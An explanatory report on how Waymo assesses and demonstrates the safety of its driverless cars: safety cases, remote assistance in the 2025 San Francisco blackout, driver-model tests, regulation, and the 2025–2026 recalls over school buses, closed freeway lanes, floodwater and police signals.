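Before October 2023, a pedestrian lying against the front of a Cruise robotaxi was an unknown unsafe situation. Cruise learned of it from the San Francisco crash and issued a recall to try to make it safe. Developers would rather discover such situations through testing.

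Engineers can't count the situations they haven't discovered, but they can track how often new ones turn up, as Waymo does for situations that could cause severe injuries. Such records help because a statistical rule called Good–Turing estimation can use them to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. If engineers sort 10,000 dangerous events into types, and 50 of those types have occurred exactly once, that chance is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The rule doesn't estimate how harmful the new event would be, and it assumes that conditions stay the same, which they don't when the cars move to a new city.

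ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to learned software. Developers who follow it specify what their training data should contain, check it for gaps and watch for errors after release. They still can't completely define a pedestrian, so data that meets the specification can omit some kinds of pedestrians.

### Limiting where the cars drive

The simplest way to shrink the state space is to limit the conditions in which the car drives. Waymo chooses the cities, road types and weather in its operational design domain. In the example of a car cutting in, eight quantities with ten possible values each gave 100 million combinations. If Waymo ruled out the worst half of the values for road grip and for visibility, it would remove many of the hardest cases, but the remaining 25 million would still be far too many to test.

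The software still has to notice when it has left its domain, for example when fog forms halfway through a trip. Some rare events can happen anywhere, so restricting the city or weather would not have excluded a pedestrian thrown into the next lane. Nenchev (2024), a BMW engineer, writes in *Challenges and remedies for developing safe automated driving functions* that developers can't fully specify a complex environment in advance, so they can't list every state of the system.

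Waymo gives its cars a detailed map of each city they drive in. It describes the map as a kind of memory that lets the onboard computer focus on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The map makes the software less dependent on a clear view of the road, but it can be wrong, as Cruise's was in San Francisco.

### Overlapping sensors and backup computers

Cameras, lidar and radar fail in different conditions, so using all three makes the car less brittle when low sun or darkness impairs one of them. Their failures aren't independent, though, because heavy fog impairs both cameras and lidar. Waymo's software also combines data from all three in a single learned component. If that component hasn't learned to recognise an overturned trailer, the car may not recognise one even when all three sensors record it clearly.

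Mobileye instead keeps its sensing subsystems separate, so engineers can test each one individually and argue more convincingly that they won't all miss the same object. Combining the data early, however, could let a car detect a pedestrian from a faint shape in the camera image and a few lidar points, even if neither would be enough alone.

Waymo also duplicates hardware. It has described a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, along with backup steering, braking and power. Two computers seldom break down at the same time, so duplication protects well against the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It doesn't reduce brittleness, because two computers running the same network on the same image make the same mistake.

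Waymo's onboard validation layer, which checks each path before the car follows it, addresses brittleness and opacity more directly. It can reject a path that comes too close to a tracked cyclist, even if nobody knows why the planner chose it. To make such checks possible, Waymo has its model produce a readable list of objects as well as its internal numbers. In *Waymo AI*, Gravell, an outside engineer, presumed from the company's 2025 description that the layer was not learned. Waymo described it as AI-based in a 2026 post, so engineers have to ask how brittle both the check and the planner are.

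### Remote assistance and the San Francisco blackout

When the software has low confidence in its interpretation of a scene, it can request help from a remote assistant. This helps with the long tail, because a person can often make sense of a scene that no model has been trained on. But the request depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty, so it won't send one if it confidently classifies a person as a shadow. The software can also reject the advice it receives.

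A large fleet can also send more requests for help than its assistants can answer promptly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant and wait for the answer before proceeding. Waymo (2026) described the outcome in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

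Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and the company recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Emergency workers moved two cars.

A backlog of requests can build quickly. According to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 agents are on duty at a time. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 829 cars each send one request every five minutes, about 166 requests arrive each minute and the queue keeps growing. A small team is enough on a normal day because cars in different places need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once.

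Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. These are sensible fixes for power cuts, but a flood or an earthquake could overload the assistants with requests of a different kind.

### Tests against an attentive driver

Before release, engineers need a standard for how well the car should respond when someone else creates a danger. Waymo's standard is a computer model of a driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). The model represents someone who is sober, alert and always looking at the developing danger, which real drivers often aren't. Its reaction time starts when another road user does something surprising, such as pulling out of a side road without stopping.

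Suppose a van pulls across the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13 m/s. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after 25 metres. A driver who is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to react hits the van before braking. The robotaxi has to match the first driver, so it fails if it hits the van.

If the van pulls out only 20 metres ahead, even the attentive driver hits it at about 8 metres per second. Software that hits the van at the same speed matches the model, while software that reacts within 0.6 seconds does better because it can stop in time.

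Waymo runs many such scenarios and rates the software as better than, the same as or worse than the model in each one, based on whether there is a crash and how likely an injury is (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*). The scenarios fall into groups, some with other vehicles and some with pedestrians or cyclists, and each group has its own minimum score.

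These tests work even though the software is opaque, because they measure only what the car does. Brittleness is a bigger problem, because the results apply only to the scenarios that engineers thought to include. A good score for a group of scenarios can also include a few cases in which the software crashes and an attentive human wouldn't have. And the tests cover only dangers that other road users create, so they can't show whether the car itself would run a red light.

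The attentive driver is also a lenient standard in situations like the San Francisco crash, where a computer could have avoided a collision that a human probably couldn't have.

### The decision to release

The driver-model test is one of twelve criteria that Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues set out. It and five others concern the car's behaviour. Those five cover predicted crash rates, improper stops, traffic law, conduct around pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries. The remaining six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, requirements checks, software bugs, unresolved risks and fleet monitoring.

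The predicted crash rate includes simulated crashes. Waymo takes near misses from testing and past driving and simulates how they could have ended. This gives engineers more data than actual crashes would, but errors in the simulator affect the predicted rate.

The owner of each method writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after seeing the results. It hasn't published all the targets. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

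The board has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues write that adding up all the risks numerically is not currently achievable for such a complex system. By contrast, Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, says that its safety case covers faults and design errors in hardware, software and operations, and then combines the remaining risks in a quantitative assessment.

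A numerical total of risk is easier to compare with a target than managers' judgment is, and harder to fudge. But it can include only hazards that someone has listed, so unknown unsafe situations add nothing to the total. Waymo's managers can allow for what they don't know, but outsiders can't check how much weight they gave it.

### Staged release

The board also decides how to release the new software. It can leave a difficult condition, such as denser fog, out of the domain for now. It can also start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage and decide how to divide the miles among cities. The division matters because the same approved domain can be harder in some cities than in others. For example, the cars may be approved to drive in moderate rain in two cities, but one may have far more of it.

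A mileage cap limits the harm a mistaken release decision can do. If a release might injure someone once every 500,000 miles, a cap of a million miles keeps the expected number of injuries to two. Starting with part of the fleet gives engineers time to notice problems, though mainly frequent ones. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, so 5% of the fleet would cover 200,000 miles in that time. A fault that appears once every 50,000 miles would almost certainly show up in the first week, but one that appears once every 5 million miles would have only a 4% chance.

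In California, Waymo also expands through a series of official filings. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Cover Sheet* (2025) asked the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan after the service area grew to include more of the San Francisco Peninsula. In January 2026, Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) did the same for further territory and a new vehicle, the Ojai. Expanding in stages limits how many new situations the fleet meets at once, but some local situations become apparent only when the cars start driving there.

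### Monitoring after release

Once the software is on the road, a field safety team reviews new problems and can suspend all or part of the service. A learned program that Waymo calls the Critic searches driving logs for poor behaviour. Engineers use these cases to create examples of better driving and retrain the software, then test it in simulation and put it through the release process again.

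Monitoring turns unknown unsafe situations into known ones. It also helps with the compounding errors of imitation learning, because the software now trains on its own driving. But the first passengers and pedestrians to encounter a fault are exposed to it before anyone has fixed it.

Waymo says that without a good critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But it derives the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same large model. If that model doesn't properly represent the red lights on a stopped school bus, the software might drive past the bus, the simulator might not generate the scene correctly, and the Critic might not flag the result. Complaints from riders and residents don't pass through the model, so they are a valuable independent check.

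### Putting the argument together

A safety case brings all this evidence into one structured argument. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. For autonomous vehicles, the main guide is UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020. Koopman led its drafting. The standard lists the topics that a safety case should address, but it lets the developer choose the form of the argument and does not require a particular crash rate.

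Favarò and colleagues described Waymo's format in 2023. Waymo has to argue that each acceptance criterion is reasonable and that the company has credible evidence of meeting it. The argument goes into a table with columns for limitations and rejected alternatives. The following example is simplified and uses invented numbers.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On streets in its domain, the software avoids swerving cyclists at least as well as an attentive driver |
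| Why the criterion is reasonable | Cyclists often swerve round parked vehicles, and an attentive driver is a stricter standard than an average one |
| Evidence | In 400 simulated swerves, the software hits the cyclist 28 times and the driver model 40 times |
| Limitations | The simulated cyclists all ride alone and in daylight |
| Rejected alternative | Comparing real crash rates, because a new release has too few miles |

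A reviewer would first ask whether the difference between 28 and 40 could be luck. Suppose both hit the cyclist in 20 of the swerves, the model alone in another 20, and the software alone in eight. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the software would occur less than 2% of the time, so the evidence supports the claim.

The reviewer should then look at the eight swerves that the attentive driver would have handled. If they have something in common, such as a child seat on the bicycle, the software may have a specific weakness that is not visible in the total. The evidence also depends on the simulator, so the case needs a further claim, backed by its own evidence, that simulated brakes and cyclists behave like real ones. Since the simulated cyclists ride only in daylight, the case does not support driving at night.

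A safety case like this makes gaps easier to find, but it doesn't itself make the car safer. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the argument doesn't show whether the driving system is good.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators also have little direct proof of safety, and several now ask for a safety case. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide framework for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, pass audits of their safety management, and report on their cars after release. They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that their simulations are credible. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these elements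 than on strict tests with pass marks.

The framework holds cars to the standard of a competent and careful human driver and rules out systems that modify themselves by learning as they drive, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If every car kept learning after approval, its software would soon differ from the version in the safety case. Waymo retrains its models and then reviews the new version before release, which seems compatible with this rule.

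The framework consists of two documents. UN Regulation No. 185 suits places such as the European Union, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The EU has also had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also serve countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it becomes binding only when a country writes it into domestic law. Bennett Jones notes that Canada has not done so yet.

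Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same benchmark, a careful and competent human driver. An authorised company takes responsibility for how the car drives. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. Under such a law, Cruise's failure to mention the dragging could have led to a criminal case.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA usually acts on driving software through investigations and recalls, only after the software has caused problems. In 2021 Waymo proposed to NHTSA that companies begin by certifying their own safety cases.

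States control access to their roads, and California adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026. To get a permit, a company must test a car with a safety driver and then without one, covering 50,000 miles in each phase, and submit a structured safety case, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that remote assistants need a driving licence and that companies must respond promptly when officials order cars out of an area, which could have helped during the blackout.

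The mileage requirement can exclude only very poor software. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 50,000 miles without a crash show with 95% confidence that the car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles, approximately. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. Most of the evidence that a car crashes less often than human drivers has to come from the company's safety case.

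### Who checks the company's case

One objection to this process is that Waymo itself writes the safety case, sets the targets and judges the result. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. This happened with the British military's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. A later review found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the danger.

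Waymo tries to limit bias in its safety case partly through the format, which has columns where authors must record limitations and rejected alternatives. The safety experts who write the case did not develop the methods it describes, and another reviewer checks it for bias. These measures should catch honest mistakes, but the experts and the reviewer all work for Waymo, which earns money when its cars are on the road.

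Outside audits partly answer the objection. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case and remote-assistance programmes over several months. The auditors examined documents, interviewed staff and spent several days watching remote operations. They found that the safety-case programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases.

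Those findings concern how Waymo builds and manages its case. The announcement doesn't say that the auditors reran tests or judged the cars' safety themselves. Waymo announced the audit of remote assistance in November 2025, and the assistants fell behind during the blackout the following month. The audit may have been right about their training and procedures, but these don't guarantee enough staff for a citywide emergency.

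The standards that the auditors apply also come partly from the industry. When TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for emergency services in 2024, a Waymo manager said the company had spent years informing industry best practices (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's experience probably improves the guidance, but the company is also helping to shape the rules it has to meet. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

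In October 2025, a member of a mailing list for safety engineers asked whether Waymo had a publicly available, externally verified safety case. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, replied in *Waymo cars coming to London* (2025) that he didn't know, but expected separate cases for different places. An outside reviewer testing such a case would need the targets, the failed scenarios and the reasons for accepting them. Companies can reasonably keep some of this from competitors, but they could show it to a regulator that has the staff to challenge it.

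## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo filed six recalls of its driving software between May 2025 and November 2026, although its managers review each release before it goes on the road and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In two cases, the same kind of mistake continued after Waymo had updated the whole fleet, with cars still passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes.

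| Filed | Fault | Cars | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | Newer software, released in November 2024 |
| December 2025 | Moving off past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | Update in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update in June 2026 |
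| November 2026 | Driving into closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Withdrawal from freeways |
| November 2026 | Moving off against a police officer's signal | 4,488 | Update from September to November 2026 |

Waymo owns all its cars and updates them itself, so a recall filing may describe a repair the company has already made. The first recall, for example, covered software that Waymo had begun to replace six months earlier, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

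### How a change in prediction affected school buses

A driver who meets a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm generally has to stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no known trouble around school buses until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes drove on because it calculated that it was in the bus's way.

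Waymo gave this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December. The fault arose from how two parts of the software worked together. The new predictions might have been more accurate than the old ones when tested against recorded traffic alone, and nothing in the filing suggests that Waymo had changed the yielding features.

The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and passed in front of it. News outlets reported the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

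Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and every car had it by 17 November. The new software prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over making way for another vehicle. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, and to no collisions.

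Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That figure is weak evidence of whether the cars stop for buses, since most illegal passes hurt nobody.

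### School-bus passes after the fix

By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its buses. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (Transport Topics, 2025) reports that five of these happened after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that it had updated its software. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. But The Washington Times (2025) reports at least three cases after that date, and Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued after the December recall.

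The fault may have had more than one cause. According to the filing, Waymo's engineers were analysing "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before the August release. Atlanta's schools told Education Week they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before that release. If there was more than one cause, the correction removed the one Waymo had found but could have left others in place. This is an inference, since Waymo has not published a cause for each case.

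One later case was caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer, which no change to the car's priorities would have corrected. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, doesn't explain why the assistant answered wrongly.

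The software had handled the first part of the encounter correctly and would have broken no law if it had waited. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's remote assistants answered too slowly because too many cars needed them at once. In Austin, three weeks later, an assistant answered in time but gave the wrong answer. Adding staff would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. For a question like the one in Austin, the software could require a second assistant to confirm a "No", but not a "Yes", before the car moved off. That would delay the car slightly at a stopped bus and double the assistants' work on such requests.

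In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The agency said that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The two statements, reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), can both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026.

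Waymo's reply is fairly good evidence that its cars improved. Before the fix, it received 12 citations in a little over seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received about 33 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, but it received none. If police were as likely as before to cite each violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate fell at least tenfold.

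That condition may not hold. A citation requires a camera or a witness and a police officer who decides to act, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to one. NHTSA will need to count incidents as well as citations, and find out what caused the incidents that happened after the fix.

Austin's school district has asked Waymo more than once to keep its cars off the road when children are travelling to and from school. This restriction would have been easy to enforce because it depends only on the time and the school calendar, though it would not have made the software better at recognising buses.

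### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to help its cars recognize closures.

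On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that lanes were merging and other cars were "all over the place". He said his car then sped up despite construction signs, lights and police ahead.

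Waymo reported both sets of incidents in a filing of 17 June, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both. It may therefore have treated a closed lane as open, or detected the closure but entered anyway because it rated the other options as worse. The filing doesn't identify the other hazards or specify how many of the seven Bay Area cars made each mistake. Slade's description of a crowded merge is consistent with either mistake.

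An example with invented numbers shows how the two mistakes can combine. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 15 to entering a closed lane. Traffic is merging into one lane, and staying there carries a 2% risk of collision, an expected penalty of 20. Driving between the cones into the empty closed lane has a penalty of only 15, so the car enters the closed lane.

Correcting the car's priorities isn't enough if its recognition is poor. If engineers raise the penalty for entering a closed lane to 50, the car stays out as long as it recognises the closure. But if the software estimates a 30% chance that the lane is closed, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 50 = 15, and the car drives in as before.

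Waymo's June update addressed both mistakes. According to NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, dated 2 July, the update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better, and made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a zone.

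Remote assistance can do less on a freeway than on a city street. At 55 mph a car covers almost 250 metres in ten seconds, so an assistant who needs that long to answer can only help the car leave the zone after it has entered, and by then it may already have passed the workers.

Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. It later extended its freeway service to Austin.

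### California's ban and the second recall

Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Some closures were marked by cones and others by patrol cars or work vehicles, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filing. On 6 November, Waymo limited the conditions in which its cars could use freeways so that they would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that a road crew had coned off.

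*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes the same total of 11 incidents from the recall documents, and *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) confirms that the last three came after Waymo had changed its operating domain. Waymo says that none of the 11 led to a collision or an injury, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision risk above about 24% per incident.

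California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into zones where people were working. The agency cited two incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. It is unclear from reports whether these were the same three cars as on 9 November.

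In the other incident, which involved no cones, Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, driving slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder, until the police blocked it there too.

The DMV said these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the events of May. Waymo can return once it shows that its cars detect and respond properly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo soon suspended driverless freeway trips in other states but continued to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

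On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 cars, some running the fifth generation of its driving system and others the newer sixth. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo was still working on a permanent one when Rivers wrote about the recall on 30 November.

### Floodwater and police signals

Several of Waymo's other failures in this period also began with something the software had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit reached floodwater too deep to drive through. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), this defect may cause a car on a faster road to slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

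The filing doesn't explain why the car kept going. A plausible reason is that cameras and lidar detect the surface of water much better than its depth, so a puddle and a flood can look alike. Software that stopped for every sheet of water would halt cars on fast roads whenever it rained. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise when the water is shallow, but a car that slows can still drive into a flood.

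As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. CBS News reports that in May Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* calls this the failure of a software patch, but the interim measures in the filing limit where the cars drive and don't change how they respond to water. NHTSA (2026) asked Waymo to amend the filing because the filing did not describe a final remedy.

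The recall for police signals, which Waymo also filed on 19 November, followed a crash on 8 May. An officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off without a signal to go and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep obeying an officer's command while the officer was out of view.

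Uber's software in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco had also detected something and then failed to use it properly. Remembering an officer's command is hard because the car must also determine when the command has expired. If it always waited for a new signal, it would stay at the intersection after the officer had left.

Waymo completed the update for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) says the rollout began in mid-September, four months after the crash.

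### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said in a public statement that the car had braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before the impact. Based on its computer model of an attentive human driver, the company said that such a driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

The claim is believable, because a computer can start braking sooner than a person, and a lower impact speed greatly reduces harm. But the comparison presumably puts the modelled driver in the same place at the same 17 mph, so it tests how the car reacted, not whether it was already going too fast.

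If the car had been going about 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked at the same point with the same force, it would have stopped before it reached the child. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which a car slows from 17 mph to 6 is enough to stop one travelling at √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. A careful driver might well have chosen to go about 15 mph beside a school, depending on how many children were nearby and how well the driver could see past parked cars.

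NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, and the NTSB also opened one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists one crash and one injury. The Straits Times mentioned both investigations in November but reported no findings from either, so Waymo's comparison is still the company's own account.

### Why a fix can fail

Waymo has not published an analysis of why the June update failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes, so the explanations below are inferences from the filings and from research on other systems.

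A lane is closed when a road crew or the police decide to close it, and they may signal that decision with a sign on a ramp, a line of cones, a parked truck or a patrol car weaving across the road. These signals look almost nothing alike. In a traffic break, the police can close every lane of a freeway without placing any object on it. A network that learned to recognise the closures of April and May would have learned about signs and cones, but it might still treat a slow patrol car as something to overtake.

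Thirteen cars entered construction zones before the June recall, but on only three dates. The seven that did so on 18 May may all have driven into the same closure or a few similar ones. If so, to work out what was wrong, Waymo's engineers would have had recordings of perhaps only three or four different closures.

Engineers test a fix by replaying the incidents that prompted it. The new software has to pass those tests before release, so the results show little about how it would handle a closure with wider gaps between the cones or with trucks in place of cones. Engineers can vary the recorded scenes in simulation, but they have to think of the variations first. In the Fail2Drive experiments, TransFuser++ performed much worse at roadworks once the researchers removed a warning sign, a change that a person might not have expected to matter so much. Waymo's software is very different from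 that research model, and no public evidence shows that Waymo's software relied on a similar shortcut.

A period without incidents after the release doesn't settle the question either. The count in the recall documents starts on 1 October, 14 weeks after Waymo began returning to freeways. If no car entered a closed lane before then, the fix would have appeared to work for more than three months. Something may then have changed, such as the software, the cities or the amount of roadwork, or the cars may not have met a closure they would mishandle until the autumn.

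Changing the car's priorities can also create problems in other situations. In the invented example, engineers could keep the car out of a lane with an estimated 30% chance of being closed by raising the cost of entering a closed lane from 50 to 100, which makes the expected cost of entering 30. Now suppose a crew has finished work but left a few cones beside an open lane, and the software estimates a 60% chance that the lane is closed. A truck ahead brakes so hard that staying behind it carries a 5% risk of collision, with an expected cost of 50. Moving into the open lane has an expected cost of 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the car stays behind the truck. Under the old setting, the expected cost of moving would have been 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the car would have changed lanes.

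Waymo's planner is learned and may not contain a single number that engineers can raise. If so, they would have to change the training examples or rewards, which gives them less control over what else changes. The school-bus fault shows this risk, since a change to prediction altered what the cars did at a stopped bus. The June update could also have had side effects. Slowing for a suspected construction zone is sensible if workers are present, but on an open freeway it raises the risk of a rear-end collision.

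Waymo's other response, limiting where its cars drive, avoids these problems only if the company knows in advance which places to avoid. The change of 6 November was meant to reduce exposure to closures, but three cars drove into the same closure within three days. Waymo may not have known about it, since crews can start late, move their cones or close a lane at short notice after a crash. Flood limits similarly depend on a forecast. A ban on all freeways requires only a map of the freeways, so the cars can obey it without recognising cones.
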